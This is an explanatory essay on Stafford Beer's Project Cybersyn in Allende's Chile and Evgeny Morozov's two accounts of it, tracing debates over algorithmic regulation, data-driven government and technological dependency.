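# Evgeny Morozov on Stafford Beer and Project Cybersyn: "The Planning Machine" and The Santiago Boys

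## Stafford Beer, Project Cybersyn and Morozov's two accounts

Project Cybersyn was an attempt by Chile's socialist government, between 1971 and 1973, to manage nationalised industry using a telex network and a mainframe computer. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, designed it with a team of Chilean engineers, and a military coup ended it before they had finished. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, has told its story in "The Planning Machine", a 2014 New Yorker essay, and in *The Santiago Boys*, a 2023 podcast.

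### Beer and management cybernetics

Beer (1926–2002) learned operational research, the use of scientific method in practical decisions, in the British Army. He spent the 1950s applying it to steelmaking, ran a consultancy called SIGMA in the 1960s, and worked for himself from 1970. He wore a long beard for much of his life, drank whiskey from a hip flask and included his own poems in his scientific publications.

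Beer's field was cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations steer themselves by feedback, or information about their own results. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who helped found the subject, called Beer the father of management cybernetics. Beer claimed that a company, though not alive, must adapt to its surroundings much as a living thing does, or fail. No head office can follow everything that happens in its factories, and one that tries will be overwhelmed by paperwork and decide too late. So the people nearest a problem should deal with it, and head office should hear only about what they cannot handle.

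He turned this into a diagram, the Viable System Model, which he based on the human nervous system. System One is the set of units that do the work, such as factories. System Two reduces conflicts between the units, System Three manages them as a whole, System Four monitors the outside world and plans ahead, and System Five sets policy. Each unit in System One is a complete system with its own five parts, so the same diagram can describe a workshop, a company or a national industry.

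### Chile's new state sector

Salvador Allende became president in November 1970 with about 37 per cent of the vote, leading a left-wing coalition called Popular Unity. He meant to make Chile socialist while keeping its elections, free press and constitution. Taking over the main industries was central to the programme and happened quickly. The historian Eden Medina writes in *Rethinking algorithmic regulation* (2015) that by the end of 1971 the state was running over 150 enterprises and held twelve of Chile's twenty largest companies.

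CORFO, a state development agency that dated from the 1930s and had little experience of anything on this scale, had to run them. Beer recalled in the second edition of *Brain of the Firm* (1981) that most of the foreign managers left at once, and that many took the company's records with them, sometimes even the order books. Chilean managers were passive at first and then hostile. That often left a workers' committee in charge, with an *interventor* (an outsider, frequently an academic) to help it understand the business. Beer was not a neutral witness, as he told his readers, but he had worked with the people he described.

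Meanwhile, demand exceeded supply. In Allende's first year, real factory wages had risen by an average of 30 per cent and consumption by 11.6 per cent. The price of copper, which brought in at least four-fifths of Chile's foreign earnings, had dropped, and the United States was restricting the country's credit. The government expected its foreign reserves to run out within a year and needed more goods from factories it barely knew how to manage.

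On 13 July 1971 Fernando Flores wrote to Beer for advice. Flores, a 28-year-old engineer who had taught cybernetics in Santiago, held the third-highest post in CORFO, as Medina notes in *Project Cybersyn*. Beer replied that he would give up any of his retainer contracts for the chance to help. The two met in London in August, and on 4 November Beer arrived in Santiago, where Flores had assembled a small team of friends and former students. The group read *Brain of the Firm* in draft, worked for eight days and produced a plan meant to show results by 1 March 1972.

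Beer offered them faster information about the economy. He argued that even the richest countries waited about nine months for a full picture of their economies, so their governments kept trying to correct conditions that had already changed. Chile could collect figures from its factories every day. It had no money for modern equipment, but he thought that rich countries misused theirs and that old machines would be good enough.

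On the evening of 12 November he explained all this to Allende at the presidential palace, sketching the five systems on a sheet of paper. Allende had trained as a pathologist and followed the biology easily. When Beer drew the box for System Five, which he had reserved for the president, Allende leaned back and said, "at last, *el pueblo*" (the people). He also wanted assurance that the scheme would decentralise, involve workers and cut bureaucracy. Beer told this story from memory, but the interpreter, Roberto Cañete, confirmed it when Medina interviewed him for *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2012).

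### The four parts of the design

The name Cybersyn joins "cybernetics" and "synergy"; in Spanish, where it sounded awkward, the team said Synco. Beer planned four components.

The first was the network. Ideally each factory would have had a small computer, but Chile could not afford them, so factories had to send their figures to Santiago. The national computer centre, ECOM, owned four mainframes, all in heavy demand, and offered the project time on one. To reach it the team used telex, a network of teleprinters that sent typed messages over wires. The state telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage, which the previous government had bought and never installed. Existing microwave and radio links could carry the messages along the length of the country, from Arica in the north to Punta Arenas in the far south. Beer saw the lines as a way of lending computing power to the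 workers' committees, and insisted that having the computer in the capital did not mean the economy would be run from there.

Cyberstride, the second component, was the statistical program that analysed the figures factories sent by wire. To choose those figures, operational research teams were to visit each factory, draw a flowchart of production with help from the people who worked there, and pick out the points that mattered: stocks of raw material, stocks of finished goods, and any process likely to become a bottleneck. Beer added the share of the workforce absent on a given day as a rough gauge of morale. Ten or a dozen such indices turned out to be enough for a plant. Medina contrasts this with Soviet economic cybernetics, which gathered a mass of factory data and passed it up a hierarchy of computer centres. A Chilean factory could also add its own index for the program to monitor,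 without telling anyone in Santiago what the index measured.

For each index the program compared three quantities. The *actual* figure is what the factory did that day. Its *capability* is what it could do with its present resources if all went well, and its *potentiality* is what it could do if someone removed the obstacles and invested properly. From these Beer took three ratios:

- productivity = actual ÷ capability
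- latency = capability ÷ potentiality
- performance = productivity × latency, which equals actual ÷ potentiality

Because they are ratios, a cement works and a cannery yield numbers of the same kind, and one program can handle both.

The third part, CHECO (for "Chilean economy"), was a simulator. Chile's planning office relied on input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Beer thought them far too static for a country trying to restructure its economy. He wanted a model in which officials could alter the connections, add a feedback loop and simulate the effects over the next ten years. The builders used DYNAMO, a simulation language that Jay Forrester had developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and began by modelling national income, inflation and foreign exchange. Beer intended to feed the model each day's figures from Cyberstride so that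 it would no longer depend on stale national statistics.

The operations room, where officials would look at all this and decide what to do, is the part people remember, because of the photographs. Gui Bonsiepe, a designer who had taught at the Ulm School of Design in Germany, led the Chilean group that built it. The room was a hexagon ten metres across, with swivel chairs of moulded fibreglass and screens around the walls. One wall carried a large animated version of Beer's five-system diagram. Some screens displayed warnings, and others could show any of up to 1,200 charts and photographs, using slide projectors behind them. People chose a picture by hitting large buttons in the arm of the chair. There was no keyboard because Beer meant such rooms for workers' committees as well as ministers. The Santiago room was a prototype, and the team talked of setting up a factory to make more, for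 every level of industry down to the single plant.

### One figure on its way through the system

An imaginary cotton mill, for example, has daily output of cloth as one of its ten indices. The workers' committee and the visiting team have agreed that the mill could weave 10,000 metres a day as it stands, and 12,500 with better machines and supplies. On a normal day it weaves about 8,000, which makes productivity 0.80, latency 0.80 and performance 0.64. Productivity usually stays between 0.76 and 0.84.

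On Tuesday the mill weaves 6,800 metres. A clerk telexes the number to Santiago with the other nine, and staff there feed it to the mainframe. Cyberstride checks that the reading is believable, then calculates that productivity has fallen to 0.68. The quality-control charts factories had used for decades could have flagged that drop. Beer wanted to know whether it was a one-day accident or the start of real trouble, which was harder to tell.

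Harrison and Stevens had published the method for telling these apart only in December 1971, in a British journal of operational research. Alan Dunsmuir, who managed the programming at the London office of the consultants Arthur Andersen, telephoned Beer late one night to ask whether he had seen the paper. Beer stayed up to read it, and the next day they discarded the mathematics they had already chosen.

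Older forecasting methods went wrong when a series of figures suddenly changed its behaviour. Harrison and Stevens built a model that gives a probability to each of four possibilities: the series shows only its usual scatter, has had a passing blip, has jumped to a new level, or has started on a new trend. When a new figure arrives, the program multiplies each probability by the chance of seeing that figure if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

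Suppose that for the mill a figure as low as Tuesday's has 2 chances in 1,000 if nothing has changed, 200 if there has been a blip or a drop to a new level, and 100 if a new trend has begun. On Wednesday productivity is 0.67. If Tuesday's fall was only scatter or a blip, a second low figure requires a new disturbance, which has about 20 chances in 1,000. If the mill has dropped to a new level, another figure like Tuesday's is likely, with say 500 chances in 1,000. A downward trend would probably have taken productivity lower still, so Wednesday's figure has say 100 chances in 1,000 under a trend.

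| What happened on Tuesday | Before the figure | After Tuesday's figure | After Wednesday's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scatter | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Passing blip | 6% | 61% | 10% |
| Drop to a new level | 2% | 20% | 81% |
| New trend | 2% | 10% | 8% |

After one day the most likely explanation is an accident, and after two it is a lasting fall. Beyond what this sketch shows, the real filter also forecast a spread of likely values and became more sensitive whenever signs of change appeared. In his notes *Project Cybersyn* (2022), the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls the task by its modern name, change-point detection.

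Under Beer's design, the warning first goes back only to the mill. The committee and the visiting team have already agreed how long such a fault should take to fix, say five days. If the mill does not find the broken loom or the missing yarn in that time, the system automatically passes the signal up to the firm that owns the mill. If the firm misses its own time limit, the signal goes on to the textile sector, then the consumer-goods branch and finally the minister. Beer thought it would be a disgrace if a signal ever reached the minister, since everyone below would have failed. Normally, the higher levels were to see only combined figures suited to their own decisions, because a minister has no use for the daily output of one limestone crusher in Arica.

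This rule was meant to protect the factories. According to Medina, the government could intervene on the shop floor only after the software had found an anomaly and the factory had failed to fix it within the set period. But the rule also involved some compulsion, because the signal went to higher levels automatically so that a lazy or corrupt manager could not hide a problem. Beer admitted that the arrangement could become oppressive at this point, and said the workers' committees should have a say in setting the time limits.

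### The algedonic meter

Beer called the signals sent up the hierarchy "algedonic", from the Greek words for pain and pleasure, because they indicate that something hurts without analysing why. In March 1972 he proposed giving citizens the same kind of signal. He argued that governments could now talk to the whole nation on television every day, while the nation could answer only at elections, and he expected this imbalance to end in unrest. Opinion polls would not correct it, because whoever writes the questions decides what people can respond to.

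The algedonic meter was a dial that a person could turn anywhere between total disquiet and total satisfaction, without answering a question or giving a reason. Groups of citizens would watch a broadcast together, with about one meter for every three people. An electrical circuit would add up their settings and show the total on a large display in the studio, where the politicians and the viewers could see it. Beer left one wall of the operations room blank for that display.

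Beer's son Simon, an electronic engineer, built a set of ten meters in England, and the team tried them on a lecturer with an audience of about fifteen friends from the project. The lecturer found it exciting, but the friends soon learned to rig the reading and plotted to throw him off by swinging it back and forth. A larger trial, in a factory, was still being planned when the government fell.

### The coup, and Morozov's two works

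On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew Allende's government. Jets fired rockets at the presidential palace, and Allende was dead by two in the afternoon. The new regime questioned members of the Cybersyn team, soon lost interest, and abandoned or destroyed the team's work. One soldier attacked the slides from the operations room with a knife. By 1975 the military had handed economic policy to the "Chicago Boys", free-market economists with ties to Milton Friedman's department at the University of Chicago. They sold off most of the companies that Cybersyn was supposed to help run.

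Morozov was born in Belarus in 1984. He made his name with *The Net Delusion* (2011), which attacked the idea that the internet spreads democracy, and *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), which criticized what he calls solutionism, the habit of treating social and political problems as faults that technology can fix. He took a doctorate in the history of science at Harvard in 2018, between his two accounts of Cybersyn.

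"The Planning Machine", a magazine essay of a few thousand words, appeared in The New Yorker in October 2014. Its subtitle, "Project Cybersyn and the origins of the Big Data nation", reflects its aim of finding a forerunner in Allende's Chile of the way companies and governments now use real-time data to manage.

*The Santiago Boys*, a far bigger project, came out in July 2023, shortly before the fiftieth anniversary of the coup. Morozov wrote, researched, produced and presented the nine-episode podcast in collaboration with Chora Media and Post-Utopia. The work took two years and more than two hundred interviews, and the podcast's website publishes interview transcripts, readings and other historical material. The title contrasts Allende's engineers and economists with the Chicago Boys who came after them. The website describes the Santiago Boys as "radical utopians" who tried to take control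 of technology from multinationals and intelligence agencies and use it to build a more equal economy, and it presents their story as important to present-day struggles with Big Tech.

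## The 2014 argument: Cybersyn and government by data

Morozov wrote "The Planning Machine" during a longer argument with Tim O'Reilly, an American technology publisher and investor who had popularised the term "web 2.0". O'Reilly wanted governments to regulate society much as internet companies regulate their platforms, an approach he called "algorithmic regulation".

### O'Reilly's proposal

The phrase seems to date from a September 2011 post, which the blogger Tim McCormick later reprinted. The US government had offered states $7.6 billion to help homeowners escape foreclosure. Eighteen months later, about 7,500 homeowners had received some of the money, while banks had foreclosed on 1.5 million homes. O'Reilly thought the government should have set a target for the number of mortgages to relieve, left the banks to meet it, and concentrated on checking the results. His model was Google,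 which lists websites without approving them first, then tests its search results and removes the bad ones.

He developed the idea in *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, a chapter of the 2013 collection *Beyond Transparency*. Autopilots, spam filters and credit-card fraud checks all regulate something, he wrote, and they share four features:

1. a deep understanding of the desired outcome
2. measurement in real time, to see whether that outcome is happening
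3. algorithms, meaning sets of rules, that make adjustments as new data arrive
4. a periodic, deeper check on whether the algorithms themselves are correct and working as expected

Under this scheme, laws would state goals, rights and limits and would rarely change, while officials would revise the detailed regulations beneath them as often as programmers revise code. O'Reilly's best existing example was the central bank, which adjusts the money supply to steer inflation and interest rates. He thought most people accepted this arrangement, even if they disliked a particular decision, because the goals are clear, the figures are public and the bank acts when it misses its goals.

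O'Reilly used taxis as an example of what could come next. He thought city rules did a poor job of ensuring decent, safe service and enough cars. Uber and Hailo used phone locations to match passengers with licensed drivers, then asked every passenger to rate the driver. Drivers who gave poor service lost their place. O'Reilly believed this protected passengers better than "any amount of government regulation". Lyft and Sidecar let people without taxi licences offer rides, so that ratings replaced the rules entirely, "seemingly with no ill effect". He wanted governments to adopt such systems wherever they did no demonstrable harm.

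He argued in general that paper rules outlive their purpose and that enforcement is too slow. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, already used software to flag hedge funds with suspiciously good results. But each flag led to a long investigation of one fund, whereas Google changes the rules for everybody when it finds a new kind of spam. He added that the government often did not do simple sums. A job-search website for veterans cost $5 million a year and had a couple of hundred users, and the agency he asked had no routine way to work out the cost per user.

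O'Reilly conceded that all this would give regulators more power, which some would abuse. When officials collect data for one purpose, others want it for different ones. Agencies investigating ordinary crime, including copyright infringement, had already asked for data that the National Security Agency gathered to fight terrorism. A system that checks drivers' speed also reveals where they go. Some algorithms have to stay secret so that people cannot game them. He proposed strictly limiting the reuse of data and letting outsiders audit it, and suggested that a traffic system need not store the location of anyone driving within the speed limit.

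However, O'Reilly's taxi example leaves out his fourth requirement, because he doesn't say who would check whether the ratings measure the right thing. A passenger can tell whether a driver is polite but not whether the brakes are worn. Drivers also learn what earns a good score. *Platform Adaptation Under Governance Interventions* (2026) explains that the outcome of a platform's rule depends on how people respond to it, so a rule can fail even when the original problem was correctly identified.

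### The comparison in "The Planning Machine"

Morozov responded to the idea of algorithmic regulation by tracing its history. By April 2014, in a talk called *Big Data; Small Politics*, he was already placing it in a much longer line of cybernetic technologies. His New Yorker essay that October, "The Planning Machine," was about Project Cybersyn in Chile.

The historian Greg Grandin summarised the essay a week later in *The Anti-Socialist Origins of Big Data*, published in The Nation. By his account, Morozov traced a way of using computers that now belongs to consumer capitalism back to Allende's Chile. The essay's examples include Uber, Amazon's "anticipatory shipping" (moving goods towards customers before they order them) and planners who want to replace politicians' fixed rules with constant feedback from citizens' gadgets. Next to these, Cybersyn looked like a "dispatch from the future".

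The clearest parallel is with Amazon, which predicts demand and moves stock before orders arrive, much as Cyberstride was supposed to warn of a shortage before it stopped a factory. Grandin quotes the essay's description of the simulator, which would let someone setting a price, a production quota or a petroleum allocation first see how the decision would play out. The methods are similar but serve different purposes. Allende's planners wanted nationalised factories to keep the country supplied, whereas Amazon wants to sell more and Uber takes a share of the fare. Morozov found it ironic that private companies had succeeded at what a socialist government had attempted for public ends.

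Ratings show how much the change of purpose matters. Beer's algedonic meter would have let citizens put pressure on the people governing them by showing their displeasure. Uber also collects feedback from the public, but it uses customers' ratings to discipline drivers, who have very little power over the company, and it decides how low a score can fall before a driver loses the job.

Others have noticed a similar turn in Beer's work. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) reproduces a diagram from a book he published in 1975, about using the traces people leave in data to support government. Beer had in mind a planned economy that could respond to individual needs, but the diagram now looks like a forecast of digital surveillance. Beer meant his tools for government, whereas most of the existing technologies that *On social machines for algorithmic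 regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) lists as able to regulate a society by algorithm came from business.

### The Observer essay

Morozov set out the political case more fully three months before "The Planning Machine", in *The rise of data and the death of politics*, which the Observer published on 20 July 2014. It opens with a police experiment in New York. On 24 August 1965, Gloria Placente, aged 34, was driving to the beach when a dozen patrolmen surrounded her car at the end of a bridge while 125 reporters watched. She had driven through a red light fifteen months earlier and ignored the summons.

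The police called the experiment Operation Corral. Officers at one end of the bridge radioed the number plates of passing cars to a teletypist, who fed them to a Univac computer holding a list of 110,000 cars that were stolen or belonged to known offenders. If a number matched, a second patrol car stopped the driver at the other end. The check took seven seconds on average. Beer's team used much the same equipment in Chile seven years later.

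Morozov accepts that feedback can work. An email filter, for example, learns from its users' corrections because no one could write rules in advance against every trick a spammer might invent. Morozov traces the principle to Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics. Ashby called it ultrastability, meaning that a system stays stable by reorganising itself when something unforeseen disturbs it. He demonstrated it with the homeostat, a machine he made from four bomb-control units. If one unit stopped working properly, the other three rearranged themselves to compensate.

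Morozov objects to using this principle as a model for government. O'Reilly asks whether a system is working as expected, while Morozov asks whom it is working for. Italy had experimented with an "income meter" that compared what people spent with what they declared to the tax authorities. It could catch a shopkeeper who spent more than his declared income could support, but it could do little about families rich enough to move their money offshore or have exemptions written into the law.

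He also thought that regulation was shifting from restraining companies to the "perpetual electronic guidance of individuals". In 2013 Westminster council and a local-government think tank suggested using smartcards to link claimants' housing and council benefits to their gym visits. The following year another think tank, 2020health, proposed tax rebates for people who gave up smoking or kept their weight down. A phone can count someone's steps, but sensors can't measure the power of food companies or the effects of class. Morozov borrows the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben's point that governments which stop dealing with causes have to keep adding controls over effects.

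This is only half fair to O'Reilly. His 2011 post was about making banks meet a target, and his chapter calls for closer supervision of financial markets. The schemes for gyms and tax rebates came from other people. But most of his everyday examples concern individuals, such as the taxi driver, the speeding motorist and the commuter paying a toll. Individuals are also easier to regulate this way than banks, because a driver's phone reports its position all day, while a bank has lawyers and some choice about what it discloses.

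Morozov's most serious charge is that algorithmic regulation treats disagreement as a data problem. Everybody wants health, education and security, but people disagree about whether the state or the market should provide them, and that is a choice between different ways of living together. O'Reilly's talk of "desired outcomes" makes the choice appear to be between slow paper rules and fast digital ones. Political conflict then seems like a leftover from the days before computers that better data collection will resolve.

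Even O'Reilly's safeguard has this problem. Governments were to copy Uber only where there were no demonstrable ill effects, but people have to agree on what an ill effect is before anyone can demonstrate one. Constant rating does no harm if the aim is efficient transport, but someone who dislikes having every social encounter scored will count the scoring itself as an ill effect. Morozov makes a similar point about the welfare state. In his view, it existed to relieve people of certain anxieties so that they could get on with their lives, and measuring how efficiently it delivers benefits misses most of that purpose.

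A guaranteed basic income appealed to Morozov because it protects people against misfortunes that no official has listed in advance, which makes it ultrastable in Ashby's sense. He also wanted communications networks that were free to use and hard to track, so that citizens could organise around causes they chose themselves. He did not propose abandoning feedback or defending the old welfare state at all costs.

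### When people dispute the goal

McCormick had raised the problem of disputed goals with O'Reilly on Twitter in February 2014. He cited a 1973 paper on "wicked problems" by the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber. In such problems, people's values conflict, so they disagree about what the problem is and what would count as solving it. McCormick asked how anyone could start from a deep understanding of the desired outcome.

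O'Reilly replied that failing to solve every problem was no reason to ignore techniques that work better for other problems. That is sensible, but it limits algorithmic regulation to cases where people already agree on the goal, and much of politics is about cases where they don't. McCormick then asked what the goal would be for housing policy in San Francisco, and the exchange as he published it contains no answer.

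Suppose, for example, that the city wanted lower average rents and used an algorithm to relax the limits on building height until rents fell. Feedback would show whether the policy was working. But a tenant who expects the landlord to demolish her building, an owner who wants prices to hold and a newcomer looking for a flat could all read the same figures and want different adjustments. Someone would still have to choose which of their aims the algorithm should serve, or how to weight all three.

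O'Reilly's example of the central bank has the same difficulty. Congress gave the Federal Reserve two main goals, high employment and stable prices, which can conflict, and a committee of people votes on how to balance them. The members use data, but the data don't determine how they should vote. To the extent that people accept the bank's role, it must be partly because elected politicians set its goals.

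The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the think tank IEET in January 2014, connected Morozov's worry with an old question about what gives a government the right to rule. Some people think good results are enough. Others think decisions must also come from a fair procedure, so they could reject even an algorithm that worked perfectly. When another participant in the Twitter exchange accused O'Reilly of caring only about outcomes, O'Reilly angrily denied it, and in his chapter he does ask for laws that protect rights as well as set goals. But he says little about how people who disagree should arrive at those goals.

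Cybersyn had the same limitation. In 1972 a national strike, which grew to include 40,000 truck drivers, interrupted supplies of food, fuel and raw materials. The government used the telex network to find out which roads were open and to send the supplies it had where they were needed, and Medina judges that the network worked. Better information helped the government work around the strike, but it could not resolve the conflict over where Allende was taking the country.

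### Medina's five lessons

The New Yorker essay was nominally a review of Medina's book, and historians soon complained that it gave her too little credit. The next year, Medina published a paper on algorithmic regulation that treats Cybersyn as a real, though unfinished, case of what O'Reilly was proposing and applies his four steps to it. The table shows her reading beside his taxi example.

| O'Reilly's requirement | Taxi ratings | Cybersyn |
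|---|---|---|
| A clear outcome | Good service, available when needed | Higher industrial production |
| Real-time measurement | A score after each ride | Daily figures from each factory |
| Algorithms that adjust | Drivers who give poor service are removed | Software alerts managers and officials, who adjust policy |
| A check on the algorithms | O'Reilly describes none | The coup left little opportunity |

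The third row fits only loosely, because O'Reilly's algorithms make the adjustment themselves, whereas Cyberstride raised an alarm and left people to decide what to do. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) attributes Cybersyn's importance to this arrangement, which passed selected problems upwards and kept the decisions with people.

Medina uses the case to suggest what algorithmic regulation might look like under different politics, and draws five lessons. One is that the state matters, because it can ask engineers for things the market will not demand. Allende's government wanted jobs and worker participation, so Beer could propose that workers build the models of their own factories and control the system. In the United States at about the same time, the labour scholar Harry Braverman was describing how computers made work more routine and easier to monitor.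 Medina adds that Beer overlooked the danger that once a program contains what the workers know, their employer may need them less.

Medina also argues that old technology has value. Chile had about fifty computers, most of them outdated, and IBM had cut back its operations there for fear of nationalisation. The team made do with what it had, and she thinks richer countries could repair and reuse more of what they throw away.

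Medina also argues that people should be able to see how the algorithms that govern them work, and have some control over them. Workers who had modelled their own factory would, in theory, have understood what the program was designed to detect. She contrasts this with the software that some American courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime, whose workings companies often keep secret. She adds that new gadgets are a poor substitute for changing an organisation. Beer complained repeatedly that people saw Cybersyn as a collection of machines, when he was trying to change how Chile managed its economy.

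The lesson about privacy bears most directly on Morozov's comparison. Cybersyn deliberately collected little data. At a dozen figures from each of 150 nationalised enterprises, the government would have received 1,800 numbers a day, almost none of them about an identifiable person. By contrast, New York's police had 110,000 cars on file in 1965. The Chilean government could not see most of what happened in a factory, and Medina believes this gave workers some protection from the state. Companies that practise big data tend to store whatever they can in case it proves useful. Cybersyn is therefore a good precedent for real-time feedback but a poor one for mass data collection, and the essay's subtitle, with its "Big Data nation", conflates the two.

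Medina acknowledges that this protection had limits. Chile's equipment could not have handled much more data, so no one knows how restrained the planners would have been with better machines. Beer wanted workers to help set the values that triggered an alert, but in practice engineers and operational researchers set nearly all of them. Workers therefore had little say over what counted as an emergency, even if most of what happened in their factory stayed private.

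Medina ends by suggesting that algorithms should function more like law, the reverse of O'Reilly's proposal that officials treat regulations like code. Societies have developed their law over a long time and through a democratic process. She wants the same attention to how algorithms are written and adopted, with institutions that can stop them from infringing people's rights. She calls Cybersyn a thought experiment as well as a historical example, since it never ran long enough to prove much. Her suggestion addresses McCormick's problem better than extra data would, because legislatures and courts exist to deal with disagreement. It would also lose some of the speed that O'Reilly wanted.

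### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals go further than O'Reilly's. In *The Agentic State* (2025), Ilves, Kilian and colleagues imagine legislators setting broad goals while AI agents, programs that can carry out whole tasks, adjust the specific rules "with limited or no human intervention". A city might tell its agent to bring particulate pollution below a harmful level at the lowest total cost. The agents could also learn from appeals, delays and even the emotions they detect in people's online dealings with the state. This would in effect be an algedonic meter that citizens do not turn themselves. Ilves and colleagues want people to be able to override high-risk decisions, but leave open what kind of oversight would make the system legitimate. RAND's *Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025) describes a more cautious approach, in which AI advises policymakers in real time.

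A human override may not be much of a safeguard. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) cites a survey of forty-one policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. The survey found that the oversight often gave no meaningful control. An official can also soften a rule for one person, while softening it in software means redesigning the system.

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2026), in *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, worries about who writes that software. Turning a law into code means choosing between interpretations of it, and the programmers make that choice for everyone in advance. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, she argues, careless use of algorithms spread the injustice of a policy that was already too rigid. Like Medina, she wants public involvement in deciding what to automate and oversight of the choices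 developers make.

The argument still centres on disputed goals. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes an American health programme that pays companies to use AI to reject requests for "wasteful" treatment, and points out that the same technology could serve a different policy. In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026), the economist Maximilian Kasy argues that the key conflicts over AI are between people, and that the people its decisions affect should have a say in its objectives.

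O'Reilly has lately concentrated on the AI industry. In *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) call for more disclosure from AI companies, on the model of financial regulation. By March 2026, he had moved on to the protocols and markets that an economy of AI agents would need (*Tim O'Reilly on market design in the age of A.I.*, 2026).

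## The 2023 argument: who controls a country's technology

In 2014 Morozov was asking what happens to politics when governments govern by data, but by 2023 he was asking who owns the machines, wires and patents that a country uses to govern. He told Veiga (2023), who interviewed him for the Argentine newspaper Página/12, that he had started the podcast to learn more about Cybersyn. His interviews for the podcast persuaded him that Allende's government had much wider ambitions for technology.

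### From feedback to ownership

He had moved partway toward this argument in "Digital Socialism?", a New Left Review essay that appeared in Spanish as *¿Socialismo digital?* (2019). It discusses an argument that the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek began making in the 1920s. They held that prices reflect what buyers and sellers know about tastes, stocks and shortages, and that socialist planners, without market prices, could not adjust their plans fast enough to keep up.

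Morozov was reviewing a book by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Thomas Ramge, who thought that data would soon do this job better than prices. A price is a single number, so it leaves out a lot of information. Passengers on the ride-sharing service BlaBlaCar, for example, can say how talkative a journey they want, which a fare can't express. The book describes a hypothetical shopping program that uses your dislike of the coating on your last frying pan to find you a ceramic one, takes delivery emissions into account and negotiates a discount. The two concluded that money would matter less and that "capitalism" might no longer be the right word.

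Morozov thought this conclusion was wrong, because firms would still have to compete and accumulate capital whatever information they used. But he saw an opportunity for the left, because if digital feedback can do some of what prices do, a society might coordinate production without leaving it to the market. A few large companies held most of that feedback. Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge wanted the law to make these companies share some of it with smaller firms, whereas Morozov wanted to use the "feedback infrastructure" for something other than improving the market.

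This looks like a reversal, since he had attacked government by feedback in 2014. In an interview with Lima (2023) for Le Monde Diplomatique Brasil, he offered a way to reconcile the two positions. He said that the market as Hayek conceived it is itself an algorithm that matches supply with demand and leaves people to react, whereas Cybersyn left the final decision to people. But this distinction is about who makes decisions rather than who owns the technology, since a state could own every computer in the country and still automate its decisions.

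### The nine episodes

The series begins with "A blast in Manhattan". Two weeks after the coup, a caller warned the New York Times that a bomb would go off at the offices of International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT), an American multinational, in revenge for the company's crimes against Chile. It exploded at 5.40 in the morning and wrecked much of the Latin American section. The listener therefore hears about ITT before Cybersyn, and the series follows both from then on.

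According to the episode descriptions of *The Santiago Boys*, the fourth part covers the crisis that made Flores prominent. In the fifth, British radicals accuse Beer of building a cybernetic Big Brother while Allende struggles with Washington's "invisible blockade". In the sixth, miners strike, a military coup attempt fails, and Beer, tired of bureaucracy, retreats to the seaside. The seventh covers the day of the successful coup, and the last two follow the survivors abroad. Morozov also covers the coups in Guatemala in 1954 and Brazil in 1964, and the CIA's own use of operations rooms against foreign governments.

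Morozov later made the series the first of a trilogy about "tech rebels who failed", his phrase on the website for its successor, *A Sense of Rebellion*. A Spanish book version, with a chapter for each episode, came out in 2025, and Casas (2026) reviewed it in the journal Teknokultura. The ten-hour series tells an engaging story of spies and defections, but Morozov stated the argument most fully in *The lessons of Chile's struggle against Big Tech*, an essay that the New Statesman (2023) published for the coup's fiftieth anniversary.

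### Cars, bananas and patents

The argument starts with the United Nations' economic commission for Latin America, known in Chile as Cepal, which opened in Santiago in 1948. Its economists doubted that free trade benefited rich and poor countries alike. In Morozov's version of their example, a rich country sells cars to a poor one and buys bananas. As both countries improve their methods, both products should get cheaper. But cars leave more room for invention than bananas do, and car workers have strong unions that keep some of the gain as wages, so car prices fall more slowly.

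For example, suppose a car costs $2,000 and a tonne of bananas $100, so 20 tonnes buy a car. Both industries then learn to produce the same amount with half the labour. Bananas fall to $50 a tonne but cars only to $1,600, so a car now costs 32 tonnes. The growers are still slightly better off, because 32 tonnes take as much work as 16 did before. But most of the benefit of their progress has gone to the people who buy bananas, and if car prices had not fallen, the growers would have gained nothing.

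Cepal's remedy was import substitution, in which a country makes more of what it buys from abroad, beginning with, say, tyres and steering wheels. By the mid-1960s a more radical group in Santiago, many of them Brazilians who had fled the 1964 coup, had noticed that a country could become more dependent as it industrialised, because a steering-wheel factory needs foreign machines and patents. Chile's payments for technical services doubled between 1962 and 1968, and some of its companies were paying for patents that had expired or had never existed.

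This was dependency theory, and Morozov is interested in the place it gave to technology. The economist Andre Gunder Frank wrote that "American technology is becoming the new source of monopoly power". The anthropologist Darcy Ribeiro, a friend of Allende's, saw little difference between a banana republic and a Volkswagen republic. On this view, a country falls behind because others have power over it, and a more inventive business culture won't help much. Morozov calls these thinkers the Santiago School, to contrast them with the free-market economists of Chicago.

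### ITT and Chile's telephones

ITT fitted the theory better than any other company. Two brothers, Hernán and Sosthenes Behn, founded it in New York in 1920, and by 1929 it ran two-thirds of Latin America's telephones and half its cables. In *ITT's spectacular rise and fall*, an essay for Le Monde diplomatique, Morozov attributes this only partly to the brothers' talent. The US government also wanted to drive British firms out of the region's communications, and Wall Street had money to lend. Governments that hoped to please the United States excused ITT from the usual duties of a utility, such as investing in the network, and customers paid high prices for poor service.

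Cuba nationalised its ITT subsidiary soon after the revolution. When a Brazilian state governor seized another in 1962, ITT's allies in Washington pressed Brazil into overpaying for it. By the early 1970s the company had sold most of its Latin American networks and kept only those in Puerto Rico and Chile, where it had held a very favourable contract since the 1930s. Eduardo Frei, Allende's predecessor, had been gradually buying the company out. Allende promised to nationalise the Chilean network, let engineers make the important decisions and extend the service to poor areas.

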